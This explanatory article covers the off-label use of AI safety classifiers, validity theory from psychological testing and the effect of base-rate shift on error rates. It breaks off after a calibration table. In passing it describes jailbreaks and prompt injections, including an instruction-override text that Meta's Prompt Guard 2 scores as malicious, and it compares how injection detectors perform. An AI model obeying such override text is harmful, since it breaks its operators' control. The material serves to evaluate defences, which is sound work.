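# Off-label use of safety classifiers outside the settings they were validated in

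## Safety classifiers, how they are validated, and what counts as off-label use

A safety classifier is a model that labels or scores text for some kind of harm, such as toxicity, dangerous instructions or an attack on an AI system. Some instead detect refusals, where an AI system declines a request. News sites use these classifiers to sort reader comments, companies to screen chatbot inputs and outputs, and researchers to measure how much abuse a forum contains or how often a model misbehaves. Developers normally check a classifier on particular collections of texts before releasing it. Other people then use it on different texts, in different languages or for different tasks. If nobody has checked that it works in the new setting, this use resembles off-label prescribing in medicine.

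### From a text to an action

Suppose a reader posts an angry comment on a news site. The site sends the text to Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, and gets back a score between 0 and 1. In Google's *Get started with Perspective API*, a tutorial for programmers, the sample comment scores 0.9. The site must choose a threshold, the score above which it treats a text as harmful, and decide what happens to texts above it. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* describes how the commenting system Talk handles this. The default threshold is 0.8, so a comment that scores 0.9 triggers a warning and the reader gets a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores above 0.8, Talk holds it for a human moderator to accept or reject.

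*RAISED* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, ran a small Meta classifier called Prompt Guard 2 on every text that an agent's tools returned, with a cut-off of 0.5. Whenever the classifier flagged a text as an attack, the software replaced all of it with a one-line notice. A false alarm in Talk takes up a minute or two of a reader's time, whereas a false alarm here can delete a whole document that the agent needed. An error rate that suits the news site may therefore be far too high for the agent.

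Developers often leave the threshold and the action to whoever installs the classifier. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) presents its classifier as a source of signals, while the surrounding application determines whether to cut an answer off, replace the rest of it or send it to a reviewer. The choice of model also affects what gets flagged. The documentation for Discourse, a forum program, gives the example of a friendly post like "I love you man" with a swear word in the middle. Perspective's standard toxicity model flags the post at the default threshold, but its "severe toxicity" model lets it through.

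### The main kinds

Perspective is the best-known toxicity scorer. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The service covers 18 languages and also scores attributes such as insults, threats and identity attacks. Its makers offer it for giving feedback to commenters, helping moderators and letting readers filter what they see, but researchers have also widely used it to measure toxicity. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a score of 0.9 doesn't correspond to how severe a comment is or how many annotators would call it toxic, even though it looks like a 90% probability. Perspective will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

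Guard models screen the requests people send to an AI system, its answers, or both. Most are fine-tuned language models. For example, Qwen3Guard, described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), classifies text as safe, unsafe or "controversial". The "controversial" label is for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. The model also assigns a category of harm from a list that includes violence and copyright violation.

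A policy-prompted guard reads rules written by the user together with the text, instead of relying on a fixed list. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* invites users to bring their own taxonomy, definitions and thresholds. This makes validation harder because each new set of rules defines a new property to detect, and a test under one set is weak evidence of performance under the next. Applying the rules is also difficult. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model applied several policies to each text at once and matched the reference labels for all of them on 46.3% of texts.

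Prompt-attack detectors look for text meant to take control of an AI system. This includes jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get around a model's safety rules, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or document that the model will read. On the page for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the greeting "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 and a text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions scores 1.000. The construct, meaning the defined property a classifier should measure, is narrow for these detectors. Meta's model card *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* defines a text as malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it asks for anything harmful. A request for a bomb recipe that doesn't try to override instructions falls outside that definition.

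Refusal classifiers detect whether a model declined to answer. *RealGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model, tests refusal detection separately from the detection of harmful requests and harmful answers. The separation matters because a refusal is not the same as a safe answer. Under the rules Lenin and colleagues used for their training data, an answer is unsafe if it opens with "I can't help with that" but then describes the forbidden procedure.

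A judge is any classifier or language model that scores another model's answers in a safety test. To see how gpt-oss-safeguard would behave as a chatbot, OpenAI had language models grade its answers and reported the share they did not find unsafe. A guard model can also be used as a judge, even if its developer tested it only as a filter.

### How a validation result comes about

Validating a classifier means collecting evidence that its output supports a stated interpretation and use in a stated setting. This usually begins with a written definition of what the classifier is meant to detect (the construct). Annotators use the definition to label a set of texts, and their labels serve as the reference. The developer then runs the classifier on the same texts and calculates a number, the metric, that summarizes how its output compares with the labels.

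Each stage can depart from the one before. Perspective's public definition of toxicity requires both rudeness and a likely effect on the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions for annotators accepted either one alone, so the model learned a broader property than the one described to users. The labels, and therefore the right answers in a test set, also depend on who the annotators are. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people and found that those who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a randomly drawn comment toxic.

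The common metrics all come from comparing labels with output. Take an invented test set of 1,000 comments, of which annotators marked 100 as harmful:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

- Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. Papers also call it the true positive rate.
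- The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful: 80 of 125, or 64%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71. It is high only when both are high.

AUC is calculated from the classifier's scores, but the table records only its decisions. Pairing each of the 100 harmful comments with each of the 900 harmless ones gives 90,000 pairs, and AUC is the share in which the harmful comment has the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a classifier can have an excellent AUC and still perform badly at the threshold chosen for it.

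Any one of these numbers can make a classifier look better than it is. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared two detectors trained to spot prompt injections. ProtectAI's flagged only 4.2% of harmless texts, but it caught just 8% of the injections hidden in outside material. Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless texts, which makes it useless as a filter. Results also depend on the threshold. The study's own detector caught 71.2% of jailbreaks at a threshold of 0.5 and 59.5% at 0.9. If a classifier works from written instructions, their wording matters too. Across four prompts, the share of injections caught by a language model acting as detector ranged from 11%, with a false positive rate of 1.4%, to 93%, with a false positive rate of 18.9%.

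A safety classifier's headline score can depend heavily on the test set, as Qwen3Guard's does. Users can run the model in a strict mode, which treats "controversial" texts as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats them as safe. In strict mode, the largest version has an F1 of 68.9 (out of 100) on ToxicChat, a set of real requests to a chatbot, and 91.4 on the Aegis test set. In loose mode, it scores 82.8 on ToxicChat and 76.0 on Aegis. The two test sets define harm differently, so neither mode suits both. The Qwen Team's published average of 90.0 for English requests uses the better mode for each test set. Averaging the scores from either mode alone gives about 86. Someone who installs the model on a new service has to choose a mode without knowing which test set, if any, resembles their traffic.

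### Off-label use in medicine

Before a company can sell a prescription drug in the United States, it has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective for its intended uses, which are stated in the approved labelling. The FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* describes off-label use as including giving a drug for another disease, in another form or at another dose. Doctors may generally do this when they judge it medically appropriate. *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (Bodie, 2021), written for the US Congress, explains that the law allows this because the FDA regulates drugs and their manufacturers, while the states regulate doctors.

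Off-label prescribing is common. Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, analysed about 1.6 million US prescriptions and found that 25% were off-label. Some off-label use has good evidence behind it. Bodie cites a study of 43 cancer drugs in which more than half of the uses accepted by a national reference work were off-label, and 91% of those off-label uses had strong enough support to be classed as "well-accepted". The evidence seems much weaker for office-based prescribing. In a 2006 study that Bodie also cites, only 27% of off-label prescriptions had strong scientific support.

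For patients, the strength of the evidence for a drug's use seems to matter more than whether the use is on the label. Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population*, followed 46,021 patients in Quebec. After adjustment for differences between patients, off-label prescriptions without strong evidence had a 54% higher rate of adverse events than approved uses. For off-label prescriptions with strong evidence, the estimated rate was 10% higher, with a margin of error from 12% lower to 38% higher, so the study detected no clear difference. The data are observational, and doctors may prescribe poorly supported drugs in harder cases, but the results are what one would expect if off-label use is safer when strong evidence supports it.

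Blankart and Lichtenberg also distinguish off-label use, which lacks evidence of benefit, from contraindicated use, for which there is evidence of risk.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Like a drug approval, a validation result covers only the stated uses. Another use isn't necessarily harmful just because it lacks evidence, and it may work well.

Unlike drugs, most safety classifiers have no regulator, approval process or binding label. Developers may describe the intended use in a model card, a short document that accompanies a model, but they can rarely enforce it. OpenAI does not intend gpt-oss-safeguard for conversation with end users, but it tested the model as a chatbot because anyone can download the weights and use them that way. A classifier, unlike a drug, can also change after it is tested. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers or a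 list of changes, as Hartmann and colleagues document, so earlier evidence could stop applying even to a use that had not changed.

Medical software is a closer comparison, and it does have labels. Davis (2024) had already extended the term "off-label" from drugs to AI in *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA's letter *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022) covers programs that flag brain scans with a suspected blocked artery so that a specialist reads them sooner. The specialist still has to read the other scans. A hospital that assumes an unflagged scan is clear is using a sorting tool for diagnosis, even though the software is unchanged, and the FDA warned that patients could die from the resulting errors. The agency sent the letter because reports from practice suggested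 that some providers did not know what the software was for. However, *How AI should be used in radiology* found that many commercial products came with incomplete or ambiguous statements of intended use.

### What counts as off-label for a classifier

For a safety classifier, off-label use is use in a setting or for a purpose that its validation did not cover. A setting can change in at least six ways:

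- Language. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but 13 languages supply about 94% of its training data.
- Speakers. A site may take a classifier that worked on one community's comments and apply it to people who use the same words differently.
- Subject. Lenin and colleagues give the example of a nurse who asks about overdose thresholds, in vocabulary that a harmful request would share.
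- Kind of text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tried prompt-attack detectors on README files, the plain instructions that accompany software. Two detectors flagged every harmless passage, and the study dropped them.
- Task. The ProtectAI detector above caught none of the plain harmful requests in the same comparison. Its makers had trained it to find injections, so anyone using it as a general harm filter would be giving it a different job.
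- Time. Slurs, coded language and methods of attack change after the annotators have finished, and the classifier itself may change too.

Several of these often change together, as when a company moves an English chat filter to German legal documents.

Using a classifier in a new setting is off-label only while evidence that it works there is missing. In medicine, a well-supported use stays off-label until the regulator approves it, but most classifiers have no such regulator, so whether a use is off-label has to depend on the evidence. A team can gather this evidence through local validation, which means having competent people label a sample of texts from the new setting and comparing the classifier's output with their labels. If the error rates are acceptable for the action the team has in mind, the use is not off-label.

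A classifier can also fail the check. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test of Perspective on tweets by members of the US Congress, which researchers had coded by hand for political incivility. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. Continuing to use the toxicity score to measure incivility in such tweets is closer to a contraindicated prescription than to an off-label one, because there is evidence against that use.

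## When evidence of validity carries over: lessons from psychological testing

A team that reuses a classifier usually has the developer's test results, but it needs to know how much of that evidence still counts in the new setting. Psychologists have argued over the same question for decades, because schools and employers often use tests on people, or for purposes, that the publisher never studied.

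### Validity belongs to a use

The field's main reference work is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations of researchers and psychologists publish together. The first chapter of the 2014 edition, *Validity*, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. By this definition, a test has no validity apart from how its scores are interpreted and used. For example, a maths test may be a good guide to which course a pupil should take next but a poor guide to how well the teacher teaches.

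Standard 1.4 covers what amounts to off-label use. Someone who interprets scores in a way that nobody has validated has to justify that interpretation with a rationale and, "if necessary", new evidence. How much new evidence is needed, if any, depends on how good and how relevant the existing data are, and on what happened in similar uses. Under Standard 1.3, developers should warn users about any likely interpretation that nobody has evaluated or that the evidence contradicts.

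Users can only evaluate a tool for their own setting if they can inspect it. The *Testing Standards* page from NCME, one of the three associations, lists the tension between proprietary algorithms and users' need to evaluate them as a major issue for the 2014 edition, with automated essay scoring as an example. This problem was acute for Perspective's users. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were or where its data came from, so users could not judge from the documentation how far the original labels resembled their own case.

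### Constructs and consequences

An employer can compare a typing test with how fast people type at work, but no comparable yardstick exists for anxiety. For such cases, Cronbach and Meehl proposed in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) to write down a theory of how a construct such as anxiety relates to other things, and then check the theory's predictions. If people who score high on an anxiety test are no more nervous before an exam than anyone else, something is wrong with the test, the theory or the experiment. Cronbach and Meehl called the whole web of predictions a nomological network.

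Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity includes a prediction that a toxic comment is likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from social media feeds made users spend less time there. This result counts against reading a high Perspective score as a forecast that readers will leave, although time on a feed isn't quite the same as staying in a discussion. The result doesn't show that Perspective is bad at detecting rudeness.

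High agreement with human labels doesn't establish that a classifier is valid either. Hartmann and colleagues point out that test sets for toxicity often use labels from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data. A good result on such a test shows that the classifier learned the scheme, but not that the scheme captures toxicity.

The *Standards* name the two ways a measure can miss its construct. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of the construct. An anxiety test that covers only physical symptoms has this fault, and so does a toxicity scorer that overlooks politely worded contempt. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct affects the scores. This happens when scores on a maths test depend on how well pupils read English, or when a toxicity scorer flags an affectionate post because of a swear word.

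Samuel Messick, in his 1989 chapter *Validity*, argued that validation has to cover the actions people take on the basis of scores and the consequences of those actions. James Popham and others objected that this confuses whether a score is accurate with whether a policy is wise. As a compromise, the *Standards* counts a bad consequence against validity only if it can be traced to a fault in the measurement, such as the two above. For example, if an employment test produces different hiring rates for two groups because they differ in a skill the job needs, the difference alone doesn't make the interpretation invalid, but it does if it arises because the test demands sophisticated reading for a job that requires very little.

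Even an accurate score may not justify the action based on it. The *Standards* give the example of a school district that tests children for kindergarten readiness and turns away those with low scores. Even if the scores accurately predict who will do well in kindergarten, the policy could be a mistake, because the children with low scores may be the ones who would gain most from going. Similarly, if a chatbot ends the conversation when a filter detects messages about suicidal thoughts, evidence that the filter detects them correctly doesn't show that ending the conversation helps the people who wrote them.

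### Kane's chain of inferences

Michael Kane turned these ideas into a procedure, which he set out most fully in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). The test user writes down every inference between a person's performance and the final decision, then asks what supports each one. Kane usually describes four inferences in sequence: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision.

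Suppose a company wants to screen its chatbot's answers with a toxicity scorer that its developer validated on news comments. Kane's chain, adapted to texts, might look like this:

| Inference | On the news site | With chatbot answers | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from the text to a score | The scorer reads the whole comment | Answers may run to many paragraphs | A little: check for length limits |
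| Generalization: from this score to the score for equivalent wordings | Rephrasing a comment barely changes its score | Answers contain lists, headings and quoted passages | Some: rephrase a sample of answers and score them again |
| Extrapolation: from the score to the property of interest | High scores go to comments that people find rude or hostile | The company cares about harm to the user or to others | The most: human labels under a written definition of a harmful answer |
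| Decision: from the property to an action | The site holds the comment for a moderator | The software blocks the answer | Error rates at the chosen threshold, and the cost of each kind of error |

The scoring link can fail, even though it looks trivial. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and Hartmann and colleagues report that its published documentation didn't mention this limit. Most news comments may fit within it, but the score for a long chatbot answer would cover only about the first paragraph.

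This reuse is most likely to fail at extrapolation. A chatbot can explain how to poison someone without saying anything rude. No amount of evidence about news comments would reveal this problem, and fixing the other links wouldn't solve it. Under the *Standards*, strong support for one part of an interpretation does not reduce the need for support for the other parts.

How much evidence the company needs also depends on what it wants to claim. If it only wants to stop its chatbot from insulting people, the classifier has to detect something close to what it was validated to detect, and a modest number of labelled answers might be enough. If it wants to call the answers that pass the classifier "safe", it needs evidence about every kind of harm that the word covers.

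### Does every workplace need its own study?

Personnel psychologists have argued most about whether evidence of validity transfers from one setting to another. For much of the twentieth century, most of them believed in situational specificity, the view that how well a test predicts job performance depends on details of each workplace. Their evidence was that the same test, used for what looked like the same job, correlated well with performance at one company and hardly at all at another. Every employer therefore seemed to need its own validation study.

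Frank Schmidt and John Hunter disputed this in *Development of a General Solution to the Problem of Validity Generalization* (1977), arguing that much of the variation was noise. Suppose the true correlation between test and performance is 0.25 at every company, and each company studies 68 employees. The standard deviation of the observed correlations is then about (1 − 0.25²) / √67, or 0.11. About 95% of studies would report a correlation between 0.03 and 0.47, and nearly half would fail to reach statistical significance. A reader of these studies would conclude that the test works at some companies and not at others, although the true correlation is the same at all of them.

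Schmidt and Hunter therefore subtracted the expected noise from the observed variation. If the correlations in a set of such studies have a standard deviation of 0.13, their variance is 0.0169. Sampling error accounts for 0.0131 of that, more than three quarters. The remainder corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.06 in the true correlations. Differences between studies in how reliably supervisors rate performance and how widely test scores vary can also explain some of the remainder. When little variation is left, an employer can rely on the combined result of earlier studies, which is called validity generalization.

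The *Standards* accept the argument only when the database of past studies is large, represents the kind of situation in question, and shows consistent results after the corrections. In that case, a small local study may add little or even mislead. Local evidence is more useful when the database is small or the new situation differs markedly from the old ones.

Small checks of classifiers are just as noisy. If a classifier's true false positive rate is 5%, a team that tries it on 68 harmless texts could see no false alarms, or seven, a rate of about 10%.

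### Range restriction

Schmidt and Hunter's estimates depend on a further correction, and that part of their work has aged less well. An employer can measure the job performance only of people it hired. If it hired those with the highest test scores, the employees' scores cover a narrower range than the applicants' did, and the correlation with performance shrinks. Psychologists call this range restriction. The standard correction uses the ratio U of the applicants' standard deviation to the employees':

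corrected r = U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

Correcting an observed correlation of 0.25 using a U of 1.5 gives 0.36. If U is really 1, the true value is 0.25 and the correction has inflated it by almost half.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that this kind of inflation was widespread. Many of the original studies were concurrent, meaning that researchers tested existing staff. Employers had usually hired these people by other means, so their scores probably varied almost as much as applicants' scores. In the new estimates, the correlation for cognitive ability tests fell from the 0.51 in Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary to 0.31, while the correlation for structured interviews fell only from 0.51 to 0.42. SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, says in *Is Cognitive Ability the Best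 Predictor of Job Performance* that structured interviews may therefore be the strongest predictor.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, contest the revision's advice to leave concurrent studies uncorrected. Another objection is that the new figures don't account for job complexity. Both sides are arguing about how strong the average relationship is, and a lower average is not a reason to return to the older view that every workplace needs its own study.

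Classifier logs have a problem much like range restriction. If a news site holds only high-scoring comments for moderators to review, it can use their decisions to estimate precision, the share of held comments that were really harmful. It cannot estimate recall, the share of harmful comments that were held, because nobody reviewed the low-scoring ones. The site could try to correct for the missing comments with a formula, but it would have to assume something about what they contain, and the dispute over cognitive ability tests shows how much the result can depend on such an assumption. Labeling a random sample that includes low-scoring comments seems safer.

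### Why classifiers transfer less easily than job tests

The variance argument attributes differences between results mostly to chance, but chance cannot explain most of the gap of more than 22 points between Qwen3Guard's strict-mode F1 scores on ToxicChat and Aegis. With several hundred texts, sampling error typically moves an F1 by only a few points. Another cause is probably that the two sets define harm differently, so using both is much like using one test to predict performance in two different jobs. Results might still generalize among settings that share a definition of harm and a kind of text, but showing this would take many comparable studies of the same classifier, and developers replace classifiers quickly.

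Schmidt and Hunter also worked with correlations, which describe how well a test orders people. A filter needs more than a good ordering because it applies a threshold. If all scores are 0.2 higher in a new setting, the order of the texts and the AUC stay the same, but a threshold of 0.8 now catches every text that would previously have scored above 0.6. The *Standards* make a similar point about tests with a pass mark. Under Standard 1.18, anyone who claims that a certain score predicts adequate performance should report the level of performance associated with that score, and a correlation is generally not enough.

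Perspective's scores are particularly hard to carry over for this purpose. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalized them on a collection in which half the texts were toxic. Few real comment sections have that proportion of toxic texts. Jigsaw staff and researchers published guidance on thresholds, but they based it on particular collections and tasks.

### When an employer may borrow someone else's evidence

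US regulators had to turn these debates into rules. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, apply to hiring tests that lead to lower selection rates for a racial, ethnic or sex group. Section 7, which FindLaw reproduces, lets an employer rely on a study from elsewhere under these conditions:

- The study meets the Guidelines' technical standards and clearly shows that the test is valid.
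- Employees in both jobs perform substantially the same major work behaviours, as job analyses of both jobs show.
- The study examined fairness for each group that makes up a significant part of the employer's labour market. An employer that can't feasibly run its own fairness study may use one without this part for the time being.
- No other variable is likely to affect validity significantly.

If the last condition fails, the employer can't rely on the study.

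These conditions translate fairly well to classifiers. A second newspaper with similar readers and similar rules for comments could probably use the first one's results. It would need to read a sample of its own comments to confirm the resemblance, much as the employer has to analyse both jobs. The chatbot company fails the second condition, since a chatbot answering questions and a reader arguing about the news produce different kinds of text. Published classifier results may be least able to meet the fairness condition, because a single average for a test set doesn't show how well the classifier works for each group in a new site's audience.

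The Guidelines may not last much longer. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a June opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that the Guidelines' validation rules violate both the Constitution and the federal law against employment discrimination. One complaint is the burden of documenting 34 "essential" items when an employer validates a test against job performance. *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the opinion doesn't have the force of law and employers can still face claims. DirectEmployers (2026) reports that two weeks after the opinion, the government renewed the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements until June 2029.

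Since then, the federal personnel office, OPM, has removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the discrimination law, has put repeal of the Guidelines on its agenda, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. No final repeal seems to have been issued by early December 2026, so the Guidelines are apparently still in force. The legal dispute is about what the government may demand of employers, so repeal would not change the statistical reasons for comparing two jobs before applying a result from one to the other.

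### The same score in different groups

Evidence of validity can also fail to carry over within a single setting, if the same score means different things for different groups of people. Measurement invariance is the requirement that, among people with the same level of the trait, the distribution of scores doesn't depend on their group.

Psychologists usually test this with a model in which the score on each item equals an intercept, plus a loading multiplied by the trait, plus noise. They distinguish four levels, each of which adds a requirement to the one before:

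- Configural invariance: the same items reflect the same trait in every group.
- Metric invariance: the loadings are equal, so a given increase in the trait raises the score by the same amount.
- Scalar invariance: the intercepts are equal too, so people with the same level of the trait have the same expected score.
- Strict invariance: the noise also has the same variance.

Suppose a classifier scores comments from two groups, and the comments range in severity from 0 to 10. Its average score is 0.10 + 0.06 × severity for the first group and 0.30 + 0.06 × severity for the second. The groups have the same loading (0.06) but different intercepts (0.10 and 0.30), so metric invariance holds and scalar invariance fails. A comment of severity 5 scores 0.40 on average in the first group and 0.60 in the second, so a site with a threshold of 0.5 would typically flag only the second. Calculating AUC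 separately for each group would not reveal this, because worse comments still tend to score higher within each group.

Differential item functioning (DIF) is the corresponding idea for a single question. It occurs when people from different groups who have similar overall ability give systematically different answers. The comparison has to be between matched people, since groups can differ in ability. For a classifier, the matching variable can be the human label. In this invented example, each group wrote 1,000 comments:

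| | Group 1 | Group 2, no DIF | Group 2, with DIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments flagged | 45 of 900 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |
| Harmful comments flagged | 80 of 100 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| All comments flagged | 125 (12.5%) | 200 (20%) | 280 (28%) |

In the middle column, the classifier flags more of group 2's comments only because more of them are harmful. In the last column, it also flags harmless comments from group 2 three times as often as harmless comments from group 1. So comparing false positive rates between groups is a simple check for DIF.

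The check is reliable only if the matching is accurate. If annotators misread one group's slang as hostile, they will label harmless comments as harmful, and the classifier's false alarms will appear in the table as correct detections. According to the *Standards*, DIF can also show that a test measures more than one thing, which its designers may have intended, so it isn't always a defect.

### Where the comparison breaks down

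A psychological test has many questions, so random errors on individual questions tend to cancel out. A classifier usually gives each text a single score, and the site acts on that score. The standard methods for checking invariance need several items per person, so a researcher has to find substitutes, such as scores from several classifiers, but classifiers trained on the same data may make the same mistakes. Averaging over thousands of comments helps someone describe a whole forum, but it removes only random error, so if a classifier scores comments in one dialect too high, their average will be too high as well.

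Local validation is easier for classifiers than for hiring tests. An employer that wants to know whether a test predicts performance may have to hire people and wait a year, whereas a site can label several hundred of its own comments in days. Much of the practical case for relying on other people's studies in hiring is that good local studies take a long time and have small samples. This argument is weaker for classifiers.

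The hardest difference concerns the labels. When two supervisors disagree about an employee, psychologists treat part of the disagreement as error and adjust the correlation between test scores and ratings upwards to compensate. This assumes that the employee has a true level of performance, but a comment may have no true level of toxicity. It would be odd to dismiss the stricter judgements of people who have experienced harassment as error. Correcting for unreliable annotators could therefore make a classifier look better by discounting the judgements of the people it serves worst.

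Jacobs and Wallach applied measurement theory to such problems in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). One example is software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Developers can't observe crime directly, so they use arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms people attribute to such systems come from this kind of mismatch between a construct and its measurement. They also treat fairness itself as a contested construct, so no dataset can settle what it is.

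Later work applied the same approach to generative AI. Bean and colleagues, in *Measuring What Matters* (2025), reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found recurring problems in how papers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and calculated scores. Wallach and colleagues, in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025), propose separating the work of explicitly defining a broad idea such as "harm" from the work of building an instrument to measure it. AI researchers often combine these steps. Separating them lets people who disagree about the definition debate it openly before anyone builds one version into a set of labels.

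Hartmann and colleagues judged Perspective by this standard and found both steps inadequate. Jigsaw gave each attribute a one-sentence definition and didn't explain how attributes such as "insult" or "severe toxicity" relate to toxicity as a whole. Anyone who wants to reuse the scores will therefore find even the first comparison difficult, because it is unclear which property the original evidence was about.

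## Why error rates change in a new setting

A published error rate is an average over a particular collection of texts, labeled according to a particular rule. A classifier used on a new forum still gives the same text the same score, but its error rates can change for three reasons. Harmful texts may be rarer, people may write different kinds of text, or the forum's rules may define harm differently. Each of these differences is a distribution shift. The kind of shift determines which figures a team can correct with arithmetic and which require new labels.

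### Three kinds of shift

Let x be a text and y its correct label, which is 1 if the text is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the chance of meeting each text with each label, and it factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y) × p(x | y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

Here p(y = 1) is the base rate, the share of texts that are harmful. The term p(x | y) describes what harmful and harmless texts look like, p(x) is the overall mix of texts, and p(y | x) is the labelling rule. The shifts are then:

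- Base-rate shift, or label shift: p(y) changes, but p(x | y) stays the same. Harmful texts are more or less common, but they look as they did before.
- Mix shift, or covariate shift: p(x) changes, but p(y | x) stays the same. People write different things, and the same text would still get the same label.
- Rule shift, or concept shift: p(y | x) changes because the new setting defines harm differently.

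| What changes | Metrics that survive | What a team can repair without new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Recall, false positive rate, AUC | Precision, F1 and probabilities, once it knows the new base rate |
| Mix of texts | Error rates within each narrow kind of text, but no overall average | Overall averages, if the old labelled texts include enough of every kind |
| Labelling rule | Only the share of texts flagged, if the mix is the same | Nothing that depends on the labels |

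*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) relates label shift to problems in which the label causes the data, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift to problems in which the data cause the label. People label a comment's toxicity by reading it, so covariate shift is often the more natural description. But developers frequently pick harmful and harmless texts separately when they build a test set, which directly changes the base rate.

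### When harmful texts are rarer

Write π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Precision is then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Take a classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and run it on 100,000 texts:

| Base rate | Harmful texts caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% | 0.92 |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% | 0.26 |
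| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 0.03 |

The classifier's error rate on harmful texts is the same in every row, and so is its error rate on harmless texts. Precision falls sharply because there are so many more harmless texts to misclassify. Accuracy, the share of all texts that the classifier gets right, rises from 92.5% to 95.0%, so a team that watches only accuracy would think the move had gone well.

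A flag multiplies the odds that a text is harmful by r/f, which is 18 here. At a base rate of 1%, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 18 to 99, so most flags are still wrong. For half the flags to be correct at a base rate of 0.1%, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. At that rate, a test with 1,000 harmless texts would typically produce one false alarm or none, far too few to measure the rate.

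The formula assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same in the new setting. If the developer found its harmful examples by searching for slurs, it probably collected the ones that are easiest to detect, and recall will be lower in live traffic. The mix of harmful content would then have changed along with the base rate, and the formula corrects only for the base rate.

### Calibration and the even split

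A classifier is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that 80% of the texts scoring 0.8 are harmful. Calibration depends on the population of texts as well as the classifier. An ambiguous comment is more likely to be abusive on a forum full of abuse than on a friendly one, so the same score can't be the right probability in both places.

If only the base rate changes, the repair is simple. *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (2023) gives the rule, which in odds is:

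new odds of harm = old odds × (odds at the new base rate / odds at the old base rate)

A team can even estimate the new base rate from unlabelled texts, provided that the classifier's old error rates still hold.

The rule explains what is wrong with reading a Perspective score as a probability. Jigsaw's reference collection was half toxic, so the odds at the old base rate were 1. If the scores were perfectly calibrated on that collection and nothing but the base rate changed, they would correspond to these probabilities:

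| Score | Half of texts toxic | 10% toxic | 1% toxic | 0.1% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 70% | 21% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 92% | 50% | 9.0% |

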